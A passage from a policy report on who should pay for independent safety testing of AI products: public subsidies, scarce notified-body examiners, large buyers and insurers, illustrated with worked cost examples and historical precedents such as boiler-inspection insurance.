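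The objection is that public money and examiners' time are limited. Suppose a full assessment costs €30,000 more than a light one and catches 30 more of every 100 unsafe systems. In a group where 20% of systems are unsafe, full assessment catches 6 more unsafe systems for every 100 assessed, so it is worth paying for if an unsafe system would do more than €500,000 of damage. In a group where only 2% are unsafe, the damage has to exceed €5 million. Many small firms' products would do less damage than that, and for them a light assessment is the better use of public money, provided nobody claims that it catches as many unsafe systems.

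Examiners may be even scarcer than money. A manager interviewed for the cost study thought an average product would take a notified body seven days. At that rate, 1,000 low-risk systems would occupy about 32 examiners for a year. If 2% of the systems are unsafe and the examiners catch 90% of those, they will find 18. They would find 180 if they instead examined another 1,000 systems of which 20% were unsafe. A subsidy that uses examiners' time on low-risk products could therefore reduce safety overall. The 2026 amendment lets organisations apply once to become notified bodies under both the AI Act and product law, but ACT doubts that simpler procedures will provide enough notified bodies. Simpler procedures also don't increase the number of trained examiners.

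Subsidies make the most sense for a small firm whose product could do far more damage than its revenue could cover. A two-person company is a good candidate if its software sets drug doses for 50 hospitals, but not if it sorts holiday photos.

### What large buyers will pay for

A large employer could insist on a deep independent test before buying CV-screening software, and pay for it through a higher price. Suppose the test costs €30,000 and reduces the chance that the employer buys an unsafe product by five percentage points. An unsafe product would cost the employer €20,000 in missed candidates and legal trouble, so the test is worth €1,000 to it. No employer will pay for the whole test alone, but 100 such customers would gain €100,000 from it in total. The provider could commission the test and charge each of them €300 more.

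That works only if customers can see how deep the test was. Otherwise, a rival with a shallow check can undercut the provider. Large buyers can judge this more easily than small ones because they can demand the full report and employ someone who understands it. They could also accept one another's reviews, which would save a small provider from answering 100 different questionnaires.

Even a fully informed employer will pay too little, because most of the harm falls on other people. If the unsafe product also costs rejected applicants €980,000 in lost wages, the same test is worth €50,000 per employer to society. The employer still values it at €1,000, and may prefer a test that checks whether the software finds productive staff over one that checks whether it treats applicants fairly. Public employers have more reason to count the applicants' losses, and a government could make a published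 test report a condition of its contracts.

### What insurers will pay for

Insurers have paid for inspections since the nineteenth century. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured, and insurers helped fund the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. Each prevented boiler explosion saves the insurer money, because an explosion is easy to notice, its cause is usually traceable, and the insurer has to pay for the damage.

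An AI insurer would reason the same way. If a €30,000 test makes a €2 million claim two percentage points less likely, it saves the insurer €40,000 on average, so the insurer can afford to pay for the test or lower the premium. But victims of hidden discrimination seldom make claims. If an unfair CV product is likely to lead to a claim of only €100,000, the same reduction saves the insurer €2,000, however many applicants the software harms. A policy limit has a similar effect, since an insurer that owes at most €1 million gains nothing from preventing damage beyond that.

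Insurers also need data on past losses to learn which tests predict claims. The UK government reports that organisations with the Cyber Essentials security controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful organisations are more likely to adopt the controls, so the controls probably explain only part of the difference, but an insurer can still use the figure to set prices. Comparable data on AI barely exist, and some insurers would rather avoid the risk. In January 2026 the US company Verisk introduced standard wording that lets insurers exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. An insurer that uses the exclusion has no generative AI claims to prevent under those policies, so it has no reason to pay for a test.
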